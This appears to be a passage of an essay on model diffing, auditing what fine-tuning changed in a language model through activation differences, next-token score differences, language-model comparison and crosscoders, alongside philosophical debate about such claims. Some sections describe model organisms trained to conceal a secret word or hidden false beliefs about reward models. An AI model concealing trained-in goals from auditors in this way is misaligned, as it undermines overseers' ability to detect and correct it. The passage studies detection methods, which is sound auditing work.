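Llama's drop with solved examples disappeared when Li and Ni presented the examples as earlier turns of a chat, so much of the apparent difference in ability came from the format. These two models come from different companies, and a model probably shares more errors with its own fine-tuned version than with another company's model. Reversals were also uncommon, occurring in 16 of 270 pairwise comparisons across four benchmarks. But chat training is meant to change how a model responds to a conversational format, so format is likely to cause unequal errors in the comparisons auditors want to make.

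Li and Ni also compared models with themselves, using two halves of the prompts, so any winner had to be false. Averaging over settings produced a false winner 18.7% of the time, against 3.6% for a procedure that made the comparison separately in each setting and required the results to agree. An auditor could check a model-diffing method the same way, by comparing a model with itself on two sets of texts. Any change the method reported would be an error that failed to cancel.

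### Shared coordinates and small changes

Subtracting one model's activations from another's requires their entries to correspond. Fine-tuning gives good reason to think they do, because a fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base model. Each entry keeps its place, and the later layers that read it start with the same weights. The entries of models trained separately from scratch may not correspond. Li and Ni trained the same image classifier with different random seeds and found that individual entries had almost nothing in common, with a reliability of 0.003 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. After they rotated one network's activations to match another's, reliability rose to 0.813.

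However, a shared origin doesn't guarantee that a direction keeps its meaning. For example, the base model might store F along (0, 1) and have an activation of (0, 5) on some text. During fine-tuning, the direction for F turns to (0.6, 0.8), and the later layers adapt. If the fine-tuned model's activation is (3, 4), F still has a strength of 5 along its new direction, but an auditor who measures along (0, 1) would see a fall from 5 to 4. Crosscoders allow for this by learning a separate direction in each model, but someone then has to justify treating the two directions as the same feature.

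Kissane and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on a base model largely still work on its fine-tuned versions, which suggests that fine-tuning usually rotates directions only modestly. This is an average result, though, and an auditor may be interested in the few directions that moved most.

The premise that fine-tuning changes little supports the others, because the less it changes, the more errors the two models should share. Minder and colleagues give the usual reason for believing this premise, which is that fine-tuning typically uses far less computation than pre-training, which establishes a model's general knowledge, so its effects should be limited. They also report that earlier studies proposed that fine-tuning mostly shifts and repurposes existing abilities instead of creating new ones, but say that conclusive evidence for this is lacking.

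"Little" can mean that the activations moved a short distance or that few features changed, and neither implies the other. If fine-tuning shifts each of a thousand entries by 0.01, the activation moves a distance of about 0.32. If it shifts only one entry, by 0.32, the distance is the same, but an auditor can describe the change in a line. Auditors want few features to change because they hope to review each change. But the number of changes depends on the dictionary, as it did for (2, 1) and (2, 3), where the same vector counted as one change or three. Auditors can therefore measure the distance without a dictionary, but they need one to test whether few features changed.

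A small change inside a model can also have large effects on its behaviour. For example, a fine-tuned model that refuses a request and a base model that answers it may differ along a single direction. If the change is small, the differences are easier to find, but their size is a poor guide to how much they matter.

### Fine-tuning as a known cause

When auditors find a feature in a single model, they usually have to guess where it came from. But fine-tuning is an experiment the developer has already run, so any difference between the base model and the fine-tuned one must come from that training. Auditors can also predict differences. If a developer trained a model on medical questions, directions linked to medicine should have changed more than directions linked to sport.

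Knowing what caused a change doesn't reveal how the cause produced it. Joshi and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, separate questions about correlation, about the effects of an intervention and about what would have happened in one particular case, and stress that evidence answering one kind of question doesn't settle the next. Comparing models before and after fine-tuning shows what the training did to activations and to refusals. It doesn't show that the change in activations caused the change in refusals, since the training could have produced both separately. An auditor still needs steering to test whether one caused the other.

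The known cause is also several causes at once, because a round of fine-tuning combines particular texts, a conversational format, a reward or a set of model answers, and a random order of examples. This matters for the sparse shift autoencoders that Joshi and colleagues describe, which learn from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under the theory's assumptions, the method recovers the concepts that varied, up to their order and scale. This is a strong argument for learning from differences, because an ordinary sparse autoencoder has no comparable guarantee. But if the pairs always change sentiment and topic together, the method won't recover them separately.

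Fine-tuning easily changes several properties at once. Training a model on polite refusals increases both politeness and refusal, and comparing it with the base model can't show which of them a changed direction represents. To separate them, the developer could train a second copy on blunt refusals and a third on polite answers that refuse nothing. Developers can train some of these extra models, but an outside auditor who receives only two finished models usually can't.

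### Pure insertion

A deeper objection to subtraction comes from brain imaging. In cognitive subtraction, researchers scan people's brains during two tasks that are supposed to differ by one mental process, subtract one scan from the other, and attribute the remaining activity to that process. For example, to find the areas responsible for retrieving names, they might subtract a scan of someone looking at an object from a scan of someone looking at it and naming it. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (Friston, Price and colleagues, 1996) criticised this reasoning for assuming pure insertion, meaning that adding a process to a task doesn't change how the other processes work.

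If recognising an object produces activity r in some area, and retrieving its name produces n, then under pure insertion doing both produces r + n. Subtracting r leaves n. If the two processes interact, doing both produces r + n + i, where i is the effect of the interaction, and subtracting r leaves n + i. Researchers would attribute all of n + i to retrieving the name, even if n were zero.

Friston and colleagues found almost exactly this using a factorial design, in which researchers vary two processes independently and measure every combination. In part of the lower temporal lobe, the activity due to recognising objects depended strongly on whether people were also retrieving the objects' names, but retrieving names alone did not activate the area.

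In a later review, *Imaging neuroscience*, Friston applied the argument to labels. Suppose an area responds more to words than to strings of meaningless letter-like shapes, and researchers name it the "word-form area". The area might respond to any string of letters, and other areas might boost its response when the reader silently sounds the string out. If researchers suppressed those other areas, the difference in its response to words and non-words could vanish. Friston thought the area would then not be a word-form area in any simple sense, though it would still be a necessary part of the system for reading. A Case Western Reserve University news report on later work quotes the cognitive scientist Anthony Jack as saying that "study after study has produced evidence" against the assumption behind subtraction.

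The counterpart for language models is the idea that fine-tuning inserts a feature and leaves everything else alone. However, a change at layer 5 alters what every later layer receives, so the difference at layer 12 includes the responses of layers that fine-tuning may not have touched. The vector correctly measures the difference, but the auditor can't assume that it represents what fine-tuning added.

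Interactions with the type of text matter just as much. Suppose an auditor measures a direction linked to flattery in both models, on plain text and on text in a chat format:

| | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 5 |

Subtraction gives an increase of 3 on chat text and 0 on plain text. An auditor who used only chat text might report that fine-tuning made the model more flattering, when it actually changed how the model responds to the chat format. The chat results fit both explanations, but the plain-text result fits only the second.

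Friston's remedy was to test for interactions instead of assuming that there are none. This is far easier with language models than with brains, because an auditor can run both models on any combination of conditions, measure each activation exactly, and copy activations from one model into the other. But the remedy only works for conditions that the auditor thinks to vary. If fine-tuning added a behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase, comparing plain text with chat text won't reveal it.

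### Comparing hypotheses and comparing models

Philosophers of science have defended comparative claims on more general grounds. Sober (2010), in *Contrastive empiricism*, an essay that first appeared in 1990, tried to combine elements of realism and empiricism. Empiricists hold that evidence can oblige us to believe what a theory says about observable things, but never what it says about unobservable ones. Sober (2023), in *Realism, Empiricism, Instrumentalism*, answers them with a principle called the Law of Likelihood. An observation O favours one hypothesis over another exactly when

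Pr(O | H₁) > Pr(O | H₂)

that is, when the observation is more probable if H₁ is true than if H₂ is true. The law compares hypotheses and doesn't evaluate any of them alone. Nobody can see an electron, but observations can still favour one theory about electrons over another.

Comparing likelihoods looks like a good way to defend differential claims. Suppose a measurement would rise by at least 0.18 60% of the time if fine-tuning had strengthened a direction, and 5% of the time if it hadn't. Observing such a rise favours strengthening by 12 to 1, and the auditor can report this without first proving that the direction represents a real feature.

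Sober also uses the law against the no-miracles argument. In his view, a theory's successful predictions are just as probable if the theory is merely predictively accurate as if it is true, so the success doesn't favour realism over instrumentalism. On this reasoning, an auditor who correctly predicts the effect of steering has evidence for one description of the model over a rival, but not for a realist interpretation of that description over an instrumentalist one.

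One of Sober's examples involves a claim about a difference. Someone samples a hundred corn plants from each of two huge fields and finds average heights of 69 and 65 inches. One hypothesis is that the fields have the same average height. The other is that they differ by some amount, estimated from the data as 4 inches. Sober points out that the first is almost certainly false, because two huge fields will never have exactly the same average. But it may still predict new samples better than the second, because the second has an extra adjustable number, which can fit chance features of the original sample.

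The Akaike information criterion, a standard way of estimating predictive accuracy, starts with a score for fit, the logarithm of the data's probability, and subtracts one point for each adjustable number. If plant heights vary with a standard deviation of 8 inches, allowing for a gap of 4 inches improves the fit by about 6 points, more than the one-point penalty. Allowing for a gap of half an inch improves it by only about 0.1, so a researcher would predict better by ignoring the gap. Similarly, fine-tuning almost always changes a model's activations at least slightly, so the claim that two models differ is rarely informative. An auditor needs to know whether the difference is large enough to recur on new texts.

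Sober's defence doesn't extend to lists of changed features. It concerns comparisons between rival hypotheses, and an auditor who compares two models and concludes that "the fine-tuned model has more of F" has stated only one hypothesis, which still needs a rival. For the activations (2, 1) and (2, 3), the obvious rivals are that one feature grew and that three features changed. Both fit the activations exactly, so their likelihoods are equal and the law of likelihood gives no reason to prefer either.

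Michael Titelbaum's *Not Enough There There* generalises this difficulty. It builds on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called things "grue" if they are green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Titelbaum proves that any process for detecting which hypothesis the evidence favours must be biased towards certain properties before it takes in the evidence, at least where the evidence and the hypotheses are logically independent. People prefer green to grue without noticing. In model diffing, the preference comes from the dictionary, and a different dictionary would lead to a different preference.

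Peter Lipton's work on explanation is closer to the case of fine-tuning, because he compares two instances and asks what made the difference. In *Making a Difference*, he argues that people often want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that the answer depends on the alternative. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. If other countries had the same drought, their better food reserves may explain why India had a famine and they did not. On Lipton's account, a good answer typically cites a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other. For example, Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a paralysis caused by untreated syphilis, because only Smith had syphilis.

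Lipton bases this on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for the one relevant difference between two otherwise similar cases. He suggests that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself. Doctors would like to compare Smith with Smith as he would have been without paresis, but they have to settle for someone similar. A developer comes much closer to the ideal, since the base model is the same network before the extra training and can run on the same text as the fine-tuned one. Lipton also expects real cases to differ in several respects at once. Developers have this problem as much as doctors do, because fine-tuning adjusts a great many weights together.

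His account also shows what a comparison leaves out. A fire needs a spark and oxygen, but people normally explain it by the spark because the oxygen was already there. A dangerous ability that the base model already had is like the oxygen. Fine-tuning may make the ability easier to trigger, but the ability itself won't appear in a list of what is new.

Lipton's account is harder to apply to model diffing because it depends on what counts as a counterpart, which Lipton admits he leaves undefined. In his example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because only Monash had invited him. People can tell that the relevant absence is an invitation from Oxford, and that the lack of one from Cambridge is irrelevant. Inside a model, what counts as a counterpart depends on the dictionary. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the fine-tuned model's strength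 of 3 along (0, 1) has a counterpart in the base model's strength of 1. If the dictionary also contains (1, 1), the latent for (0, 1) is active only in the fine-tuned model and has no counterpart. By Lipton's test, the same training run strengthened the feature under the first dictionary and introduced it under the second.

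## Comparing two models without a dictionary of features

If the list of changes depends on the dictionary, an auditor can try to compare models without one. Some methods subtract one model's activations from the other's, some subtract the scores the two models give to possible next tokens, and some compare only the texts the models write. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known, unusual property. Because the researchers know what the training was, they can grade an auditor's guess about it.

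### Averaging the difference in activations

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. They ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and recorded the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens. At each of the five positions they subtracted the base activation from the fine-tuned one and averaged the result over all the texts:

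δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − base activation)

Averaging the differences across texts keeps what fine-tuning changed on nearly every text and cancels much of the rest. If the differences on three texts are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the average is (2, 0).

The researchers then used two existing tools to turn the vector δ into something a person could read. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which converts an activation into scores for the next token, directly to δ. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of δ into the model while it processes a short prompt that repeats one word after another, and records which token the model predicts next. Another language model picks the scale. The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model while it answered 20 unrelated prompts, adding δ at every token at the highest strength that still gave coherent text.

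One of the organisms was a Qwen 2.5 7B model that came to prefer cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope's top tokens for it included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

The full test covered 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as bad advice on baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful advice in one field, such as finance, and then misbehaved more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Six played a guessing game while concealing a secret word, and the last was the cat model. An agent running on GPT-5 received the tokens and the steered answers, could send up to five prompts to both models, and had to identify the purpose of the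 fine-tuning. Another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where a 2 generally meant the agent had the broad subject right.

The agent with the activation results scored at least 2 on 91% of the organisms and at least 4 on 30%. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results reached those scores on 39% and 1%. Even without prompts, the agent with the activation results scored at least 2 on 82% of the organisms.

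To find out whether the models relied on this shift, the researchers replaced the part of each fine-tuned activation that lay along δ with the base model's part. For example, if δ points along (1, 0), the base activation is (1, 3), and the fine-tuned activation is (4, 5), the replacement is (1, 5). This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. It improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it worsened those predictions too, but replacing activations along other directions worsened them about as much, so that result is hard to interpret.

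Minder, Slocum and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. Every fine-tuning text was about the same subject, so a model could improve its predictions by always leaning towards that subject, even on unrelated text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal numbers no agent averaged above 2. The added text sometimes weakened the false beliefs too, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B. Broad chat tuning, the kind of training that auditors most often have to examine, left little or no trace. The 91% therefore applies to easy cases, and the researchers warn against treating narrow model organisms as realistic stand-ins.

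The average change can also be small or zero when some activations change a lot. If fine-tuning moves activations by 4 along some direction on one token in a hundred and doesn't change the others, the average moves by 0.04. If it moves them by 2 on half the texts and by −2 on the other half, the average doesn't move.

### Counting changes in next-token scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, leave activations aside and work from the scores, or logits, that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, they compute

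Δ(v, x) = fine-tuned model's score for v − base model's score for v

With the recommended settings, an auditor takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. The result is the tokens that appear on the most lists. In a Qwen3 1.7B model that had learned false facts about cakes, the score for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average.

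Comparing scores requires less than subtracting activations, because the entries of the two models' activations need not correspond as long as both models divide text into the same tokens. Only the ranking of the score increases within a context matters, so an error that raised every score in that context by the same amount would make no difference. The auditor still has to choose how to combine the score differences across contexts. Kocher and colleagues report that simply averaging them, or taking their median, gave noisy or empty results on their organisms.

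Versions of the cake model were trained with increasing amounts of ordinary text, up to two ordinary texts per fine-tuning document. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent given its results earned better grades. But the comparison covered only one family of model organisms, and it used the logit lens to read the activation differences. Minder, Slocum and colleagues had found the logit lens weaker than Patchscope, so Diff Mining's lead may be smaller when Patchscope is used instead.

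A more demanding test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training, and then to conceal them. A single pass over web text brought up tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" ranked high, for example, matching a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. Other texts brought up tokens related to other beliefs, such as words for colours on multilingual text, matching a belief about Spanish answers that mention a colour, and "odds" on a set of mathematics problems, matching a belief about how to write probabilities. A token's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning did not affect that subject.

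Counting produces one list even if fine-tuning changed several things. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the largest score increases in a table M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximated it as

M ≈ WH

where no entry of W or H is negative. Each row of H is a "topic", a weighted list of tokens, and W gives the strength of each topic in each context. They applied this with five topics to a model trained on both cake facts and false claims about comments in computer code. One topic collected words about baking in English and Chinese. Another was mostly about code but included "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals, which the researchers trace to the headings of the training documents.

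A topic in this table works much like a latent in a dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, lists the technique among the alternatives to sparse autoencoders for extracting features. The auditor chooses the number of topics, and a different number could divide the same score differences differently. The counting version of Diff Mining uses no dictionary, but the version that separates several changes learns one for scores.

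### Letting a language model describe the difference

An outside auditor often has only two models' answers to compare. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tests how well a language model can find differences from those answers alone. The researchers collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the differences within each pair. They grouped similar differences, had Gemini summarise each group as a hypothesis such as "the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers", and dropped groups in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model.

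The rival method used a sparse autoencoder trained on a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, which processed the answers of the two models being compared. The researchers looked for latents that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and used Gemini to turn these into hypotheses. The dictionary described the text of the answers and was not applied to the internals of the two models.

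For each hypothesis, a judge model read answers to 500 new prompts. The researchers measured how often the hypothesis applied and, when it did, how often it pointed to the right model. The two methods did about equally well. On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both detected the harmful advice. One hypothesis from the method without a dictionary applied to only 3.4% of prompts but pointed to the right model every time it applied. Only this method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

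Neither method found the planted property in a Gemma 2 9B model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Both found that its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, which was true but a side effect of the training. The model did make the assumption when someone asked it what to wear to a wedding. But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to bring out the assumption. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the models was not significant. Another 513 promising prompts, chosen from almost 20,000, gave the same result. The judge was also unreliable. Given two answers about packing for Morocco with almost the same wording, it labelled "especially for women" as assuming a female reader in one but not in the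 other.

This failure is little evidence about whether a dictionary of Gemma's own activations would have helped, because neither method used those activations. The paper suggests that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but does not test this. An auditor who relied on either method could report only that the comparison found no such change on those 1,000 prompts.

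### What a dictionary adds

If such simple comparisons work, a dictionary has to earn its cost. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, offer evidence that it can. They argue that ordinary crosscoders miss narrow fine-tuning because training rewards them for rebuilding activations. A small, rare change hardly affects the rebuilding, so the limited number of active latents goes to what the two models share. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that need not be shared and adds a penalty to the training objective:

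‖(b − a) − (b̂ − â)‖²

Here a and b are the base and fine-tuned activations, and b̂ − â is the difference that the reserved latents predict. The penalty pushes those latents to account for the change itself. The researchers also included answers written by each model in the training data and ran them through both models.

They tested the method on ten organisms of the same kinds as before. For each organism, they took the three reserved latents whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the base model. The method succeeded if the planted behaviour matched both the effect of steering with one of these latents and the texts on which that latent was most active. It succeeded on all ten organisms, while a crosscoder with a designated set of shared latents succeeded on six. Two plainer crosscoders, allowing about 200 and 400 active latents per token, did worse. One passage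 of the paper reports four successes for each, but another lists five for the version allowing about 200. The paper also calls the competing methods' failures false positives, although they are misses.

The researchers tested for false positives on only one model, a Llama model that they compared with an identical copy of itself. On a scale where 0.5 means that a latent's direction is equally long in both models, every reserved latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a systematic effect when they steered with it.

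The claim that Delta-Crosscoder matches methods that don't use a dictionary is weaker. Kassem and colleagues did not run the Activation Difference Lens. They compared their grades with the best ones published for it, which a different grader gave from different evidence. The two methods got similar grades for false facts and emergent misalignment and perfect grades on the secret word, but the Activation Difference Lens did better on the cat model. Kassem and colleagues stress that their method doesn't need an agent to question the model. But the agent that used activation differences had recognised the broad subject in 82% of organisms without asking anything. Kassem and colleagues also trained the crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, which by default included the fine-tuning data. In two settings they left that data out and still found latents with the same effects.

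The dictionary has shown no clear advantage in identifying what a model was fine-tuned for, but it is better at separating changes. In the models with emergent misalignment, Delta-Crosscoder found two latents, the first of which made answers more harmful when turned up. Turning up the second made the models refuse even harmless requests, and turning it down made them comply with dangerous ones. An average difference would combine the two in a single vector, and an auditor would have no reason to split that vector one way rather than another. Each latent also comes with the texts on which it is most active, context that averaging discards.

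Steering with each latent separately is some evidence for the division, but it doesn't show that there were exactly two changes. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged the dictionary to about 114,000 latents, they found around six related latents, tied to distinct harmful behaviours, where the smaller dictionary had given one or two.

### The difference and its label

The vector δ and the score differences are computed by subtraction, so they don't assume that features are real. Interpretation begins with the next step. Patchscope treats an average difference as though it were an activation the model might produce, and a language model chooses the scale that gives the best reading. The method has therefore already favoured results that people can understand before an auditor sees "cat" and "kitty".

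The auditor can then make a claim about the model's history or about what the model contains. "Someone fine-tuned this model on texts about cakes" is about its history. Whether it is true doesn't depend on any view about features, and anyone with the training data can check it. The graders in these experiments mostly marked claims of this kind. "Fine-tuning strengthened the model's concept of cake" is about what the model contains, and a good grade for the first claim does not establish it. An auditor can get the history right because the vector carries a trace of the training texts, even if the model doesn't use that trace as a concept.

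It is sometimes hard to tell from the tokens even what changed in the model. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, came fifth on the list of tokens for the model with 52 false beliefs. The belief behind it was that reward models penalise a particular way of writing Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues could match the token to the belief because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor without that list would have known to ask about Kotlin, but might have reported that the model had come to favour the language.

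One secret-word model was trained never to reveal its word, "smile". Diff Mining's list for this model included "photographers", "selfies", "emojis" and "photos". Someone who saw only the list might well label the change "photography", which would be misleading even though the score differences were correct.

A realist would say that there is a fact about what the training changed, that it concerned smiling, and that "photography" is wrong however well it fits the list. They could add that the model represents the forbidden word but the training blocks it, so related words rise instead. Diff Mining doesn't test that explanation, which requires evidence from inside the model. An instrumentalist would judge the label by its use. "Photography" summarises the raised tokens quite well, but it would predict the model's hints in the guessing game badly, and "smile" would predict them better. The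 instrumentalist can therefore also reject "photography", without claiming anything about what the model represents.

Instrumentalists and realists disagree when rival labels predict about equally well. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one produced more tables. The method without a dictionary produced the label "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The label from the sparse autoencoder method described more use of the vertical bars and hyphens that mark out a table in plain text. On new prompts, the first label identified the right version 96.5% of the time and the second 95.7%. For an instrumentalist, both are good descriptions, and the first is more useful for deciding whether users will like the new version. A realist would still ask whether training changed a preference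 for organising information or a habit of typing certain characters.

Whether a label names what changed or only predicts behavior matters in practice. An auditor could ask both versions of the model for web pages, where tables use different characters. If the newer version still makes more tables, the label about bars and hyphens has failed, and realists and instrumentalists would both drop it. But an auditor can run only some of the possible tests. A realist who has settled on "prefers tables" believes the label names what changed, and so has a reason to expect it to hold in untested formats. An instrumentalist has only the label's record so far, and would want that record to include prompts like the ones the model will receive in use.

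## How a shared dictionary can report differences that do not exist

Auditors usually want a list of the concepts that fine-tuning introduced. Researchers can try to get one from a crosscoder by sorting its latents into those that both models use and those that only one model uses, but Minder and colleagues showed that this sorting can be badly wrong. They trained two crosscoders on the same base model and chat model. In one, 3,176 latents were classified as exclusive to the chat model, and in the other, 134 were, mainly because the two crosscoders enforced sparsity in different ways.

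### How a crosscoder sorts its latents

Researchers run both models on the same text and record both activations on each token. If a is the base model's activation and b the fine-tuned model's, the crosscoder gives each latent a single strength:

f = max(0, u·a + v·b + s)

Here u and v are lists of weights, one for each model, and s is a constant. The dot is the sum of the products of matching entries. Since f combines both activations into one number, it doesn't show which model was responsible for its value.

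The crosscoder then rebuilds the two activations separately. Each latent has a direction p for the base model and a direction q for the fine-tuned model, and these can have any length:

â = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₘpₘ

b̂ = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + fₘqₘ

The full version adds a constant to each sum. In the form that Lindsey and colleagues proposed, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ[f₁(‖p₁‖ + ‖q₁‖) + … + fₘ(‖pₘ‖ + ‖qₘ‖)]

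The first two terms penalise errors in rebuilding each model's activation, and the last is the sparsity penalty. It multiplies each latent's strength by the sum of the lengths of its two directions. Without this weighting, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt activations. Researchers call this version the L1 crosscoder, after the L1 norm, which is a sum of absolute values.

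The lengths also serve to sort the latents. If a latent is no use for rebuilding the base model's activations, training has no reason to pay for p, and its length should fall to zero. Minder and colleagues measure this with

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖q‖ − ‖p‖) / max(‖p‖, ‖q‖))

which is 0 if only the base model uses the latent, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 1 if only the fine-tuned model uses it. They count latents from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, those up to 0.1 as exclusive to the base model and those from 0.9 as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. A latent with lengths 0.2 and 1 scores exactly 0.9. Other researchers, including Kassem and colleagues, divide one length by the sum of the two, which gives the same latent 0.83, so cut-offs from different papers are not interchangeable.

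Adding the two lengths has a large effect. Lindsey and colleagues note that one could instead join p and q into a single vector and penalise its length, √(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²). Suppose q has length 1 and p has length 0.1. Shortening p to zero reduces the sum by 0.1 but reduces the length of the single vector by only 0.005. The sum therefore keeps pushing a short direction to zero, while the alternative nearly stops pushing. Anthropic researchers later reported that the alternative doesn't produce exclusive latents at all. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum, but said the alternative might be better for work that doesn't need to find model-specific features.

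With the sum, Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model produced the three groups of latents described earlier. They read the exclusive latents as features the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. Some of the base model's exclusive latents fitted this reading well, since they were active on conversations with an assistant unlike the one Claude became. But the researchers had picked these examples by hand from a set that was mostly hard to interpret.

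Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents, which fell into the same three groups, with about 225 exclusive to the chat model and 60 to the base model. One base-model latent seemed to be active where an assistant begins to answer an instruction. They suggested that fine-tuning might need to delete and replace outdated representations of this kind. The three groups are therefore not peculiar to Claude, but we can't conclude from the replication that they reflect the models, because it used the same kind of penalty.

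### Shrinkage

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction and fine-tuning has strengthened it. Whenever the latent for this concept is active, the fine-tuned model's activation has a strength of 1 along the direction and the base model's has a strength of 0.35. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the latent's own strength be 1 and λ be 0.8. If c is the concept's strength in one model and d is the length of the latent's direction in that model, training chooses d to minimise

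(c − d)² + 0.8d, with d ≥ 0

The minimum is at d = c − 0.4, or at zero if c is below 0.4. The fine-tuned model's direction therefore has length 0.6. The base model's has length zero, because leaving the concept out adds 0.35² = 0.12 to the loss, while rebuilding it exactly would add 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28. The latent's score is Δ = 1, so an auditor would report that fine-tuning introduced a concept that the base model already had at about a third of the strength. With the true strengths, the score would be 0.83, which is outside both the shared and the exclusive range.

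Minder and colleagues call this error Complete Shrinkage. The base model's 0.35 is still in its activations, but it is now part of the reconstruction error, and the lengths of the directions no longer show it.

The case for differential claims relied on errors cancelling when both models go through the same method, and in this example they nearly do. Training shortened one direction by 0.4 and the other by 0.35, so the gap between the lengths is 0.6 when the true gap is 0.65. An auditor who reported only the gap would be almost right. But the sorting depends on the ratio of the lengths, and subtracting similar amounts from both distorts that ratio, most of all when one length is small. A concept half as strong in the base model would get lengths of 0.1 and 0.6, and its score of 0.92 would also count as exclusive. The error turns a claim that a concept became stronger into a claim that it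 is new, which requires showing that the base model lacked it.

The result also depends on λ, which the researcher sets. If λ were 0.2, the lengths in the original example would be 0.9 and 0.25, the score would be 0.86, and the latent would no longer count as exclusive.

### Decoupling

The other artefact can appear even if nothing shrinks. Minder and colleagues illustrate it with a concept that both models store along the same direction but activate on somewhat different texts. Suppose the concept is active on 100 tokens in the base model and 100 in the chat model, with 80 in common. Its strength is 1 whenever it is active, and its direction has length 1.

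A person would probably want three latents to describe this. A shared latent would cover the 80 common tokens, and each model would have an exclusive latent for its other 20. A crosscoder can also manage with two: a chat-only latent for all 100 of the chat model's tokens and a base-only latent for all 100 of the base model's. Both versions rebuild every activation exactly. The penalty, in units of λ, is also the same:

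three latents: 80 × (1 + 1) + 20 + 20 = 200

two latents: 100 + 100 = 200

Training with the L1 penalty therefore does not favor the description with a shared latent, and the version with two latents leaves a dictionary entry free for something else. If training produces the two-latent version, an auditor will see one concept vanish during fine-tuning and another appear, even though there is only one concept and both models represent it the same way on most of the tokens where it occurs. Minder and colleagues call this Latent Decoupling.

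Decoupling resembles the earlier case of the activations (2, 1) and (2, 3), which one dictionary described as a single change and another as three. In that case the penalty favoured one of the reports, but in decoupling it is equal for both, so chance details of the training run could decide whether an auditor reports a new concept.

Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in a real L1 crosscoder. They compared the chat-only latents' directions in the chat model with the base-only latents' directions in the base model, and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mostly in different contexts, and some pairs were almost never active together, which suggests that the two models use the same direction on different texts. In other pairs, the two latents were often active together and look like one concept split in two.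 Only 3% of the chat-only latents belonged to one of the 109 pairs, but decoupling doesn't require a single matching latent, because several base-model latents can together reconstruct a concept.

### Going back to the base model's activations

To find out how many exclusive latents were false, Minder and colleagues needed a measure that didn't depend on the lengths of the directions. They take a latent that is supposedly exclusive to the chat model, keep its strengths f and its chat direction q, and ask how well it accounts for the base model's actual activations. They choose the multiplier β that minimises

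sum over tokens of ‖β f q − a‖²

They do the same with the chat model's activations and divide the base model's β by the chat model's, a method they call Latent Scaling. The ratio should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both models have equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.35, which is correct even though the base direction has length zero. β is rarely exactly zero, even for a truly new concept, because some overlap with other features is normal in superposition. Dividing by the chat model's β puts the result on a common scale but doesn't remove that overlap.

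The method can also show which error occurred. A concept that has shrunk away should appear in the base model's reconstruction error, while one that has decoupled should appear in the base model's rebuilt activation, where other latents supply it. Minder and colleagues therefore calculate the ratio for each part and accept a latent as specific to the chat model only if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the rebuilt activation. The shrinkage example fails because its ratio for the error is 0.35. In the decoupling example, the base model has the concept on 80 of the 100 tokens where the chat-only latent is active, so the ratio for the rebuilt activation is 0.8 and that latent fails too.

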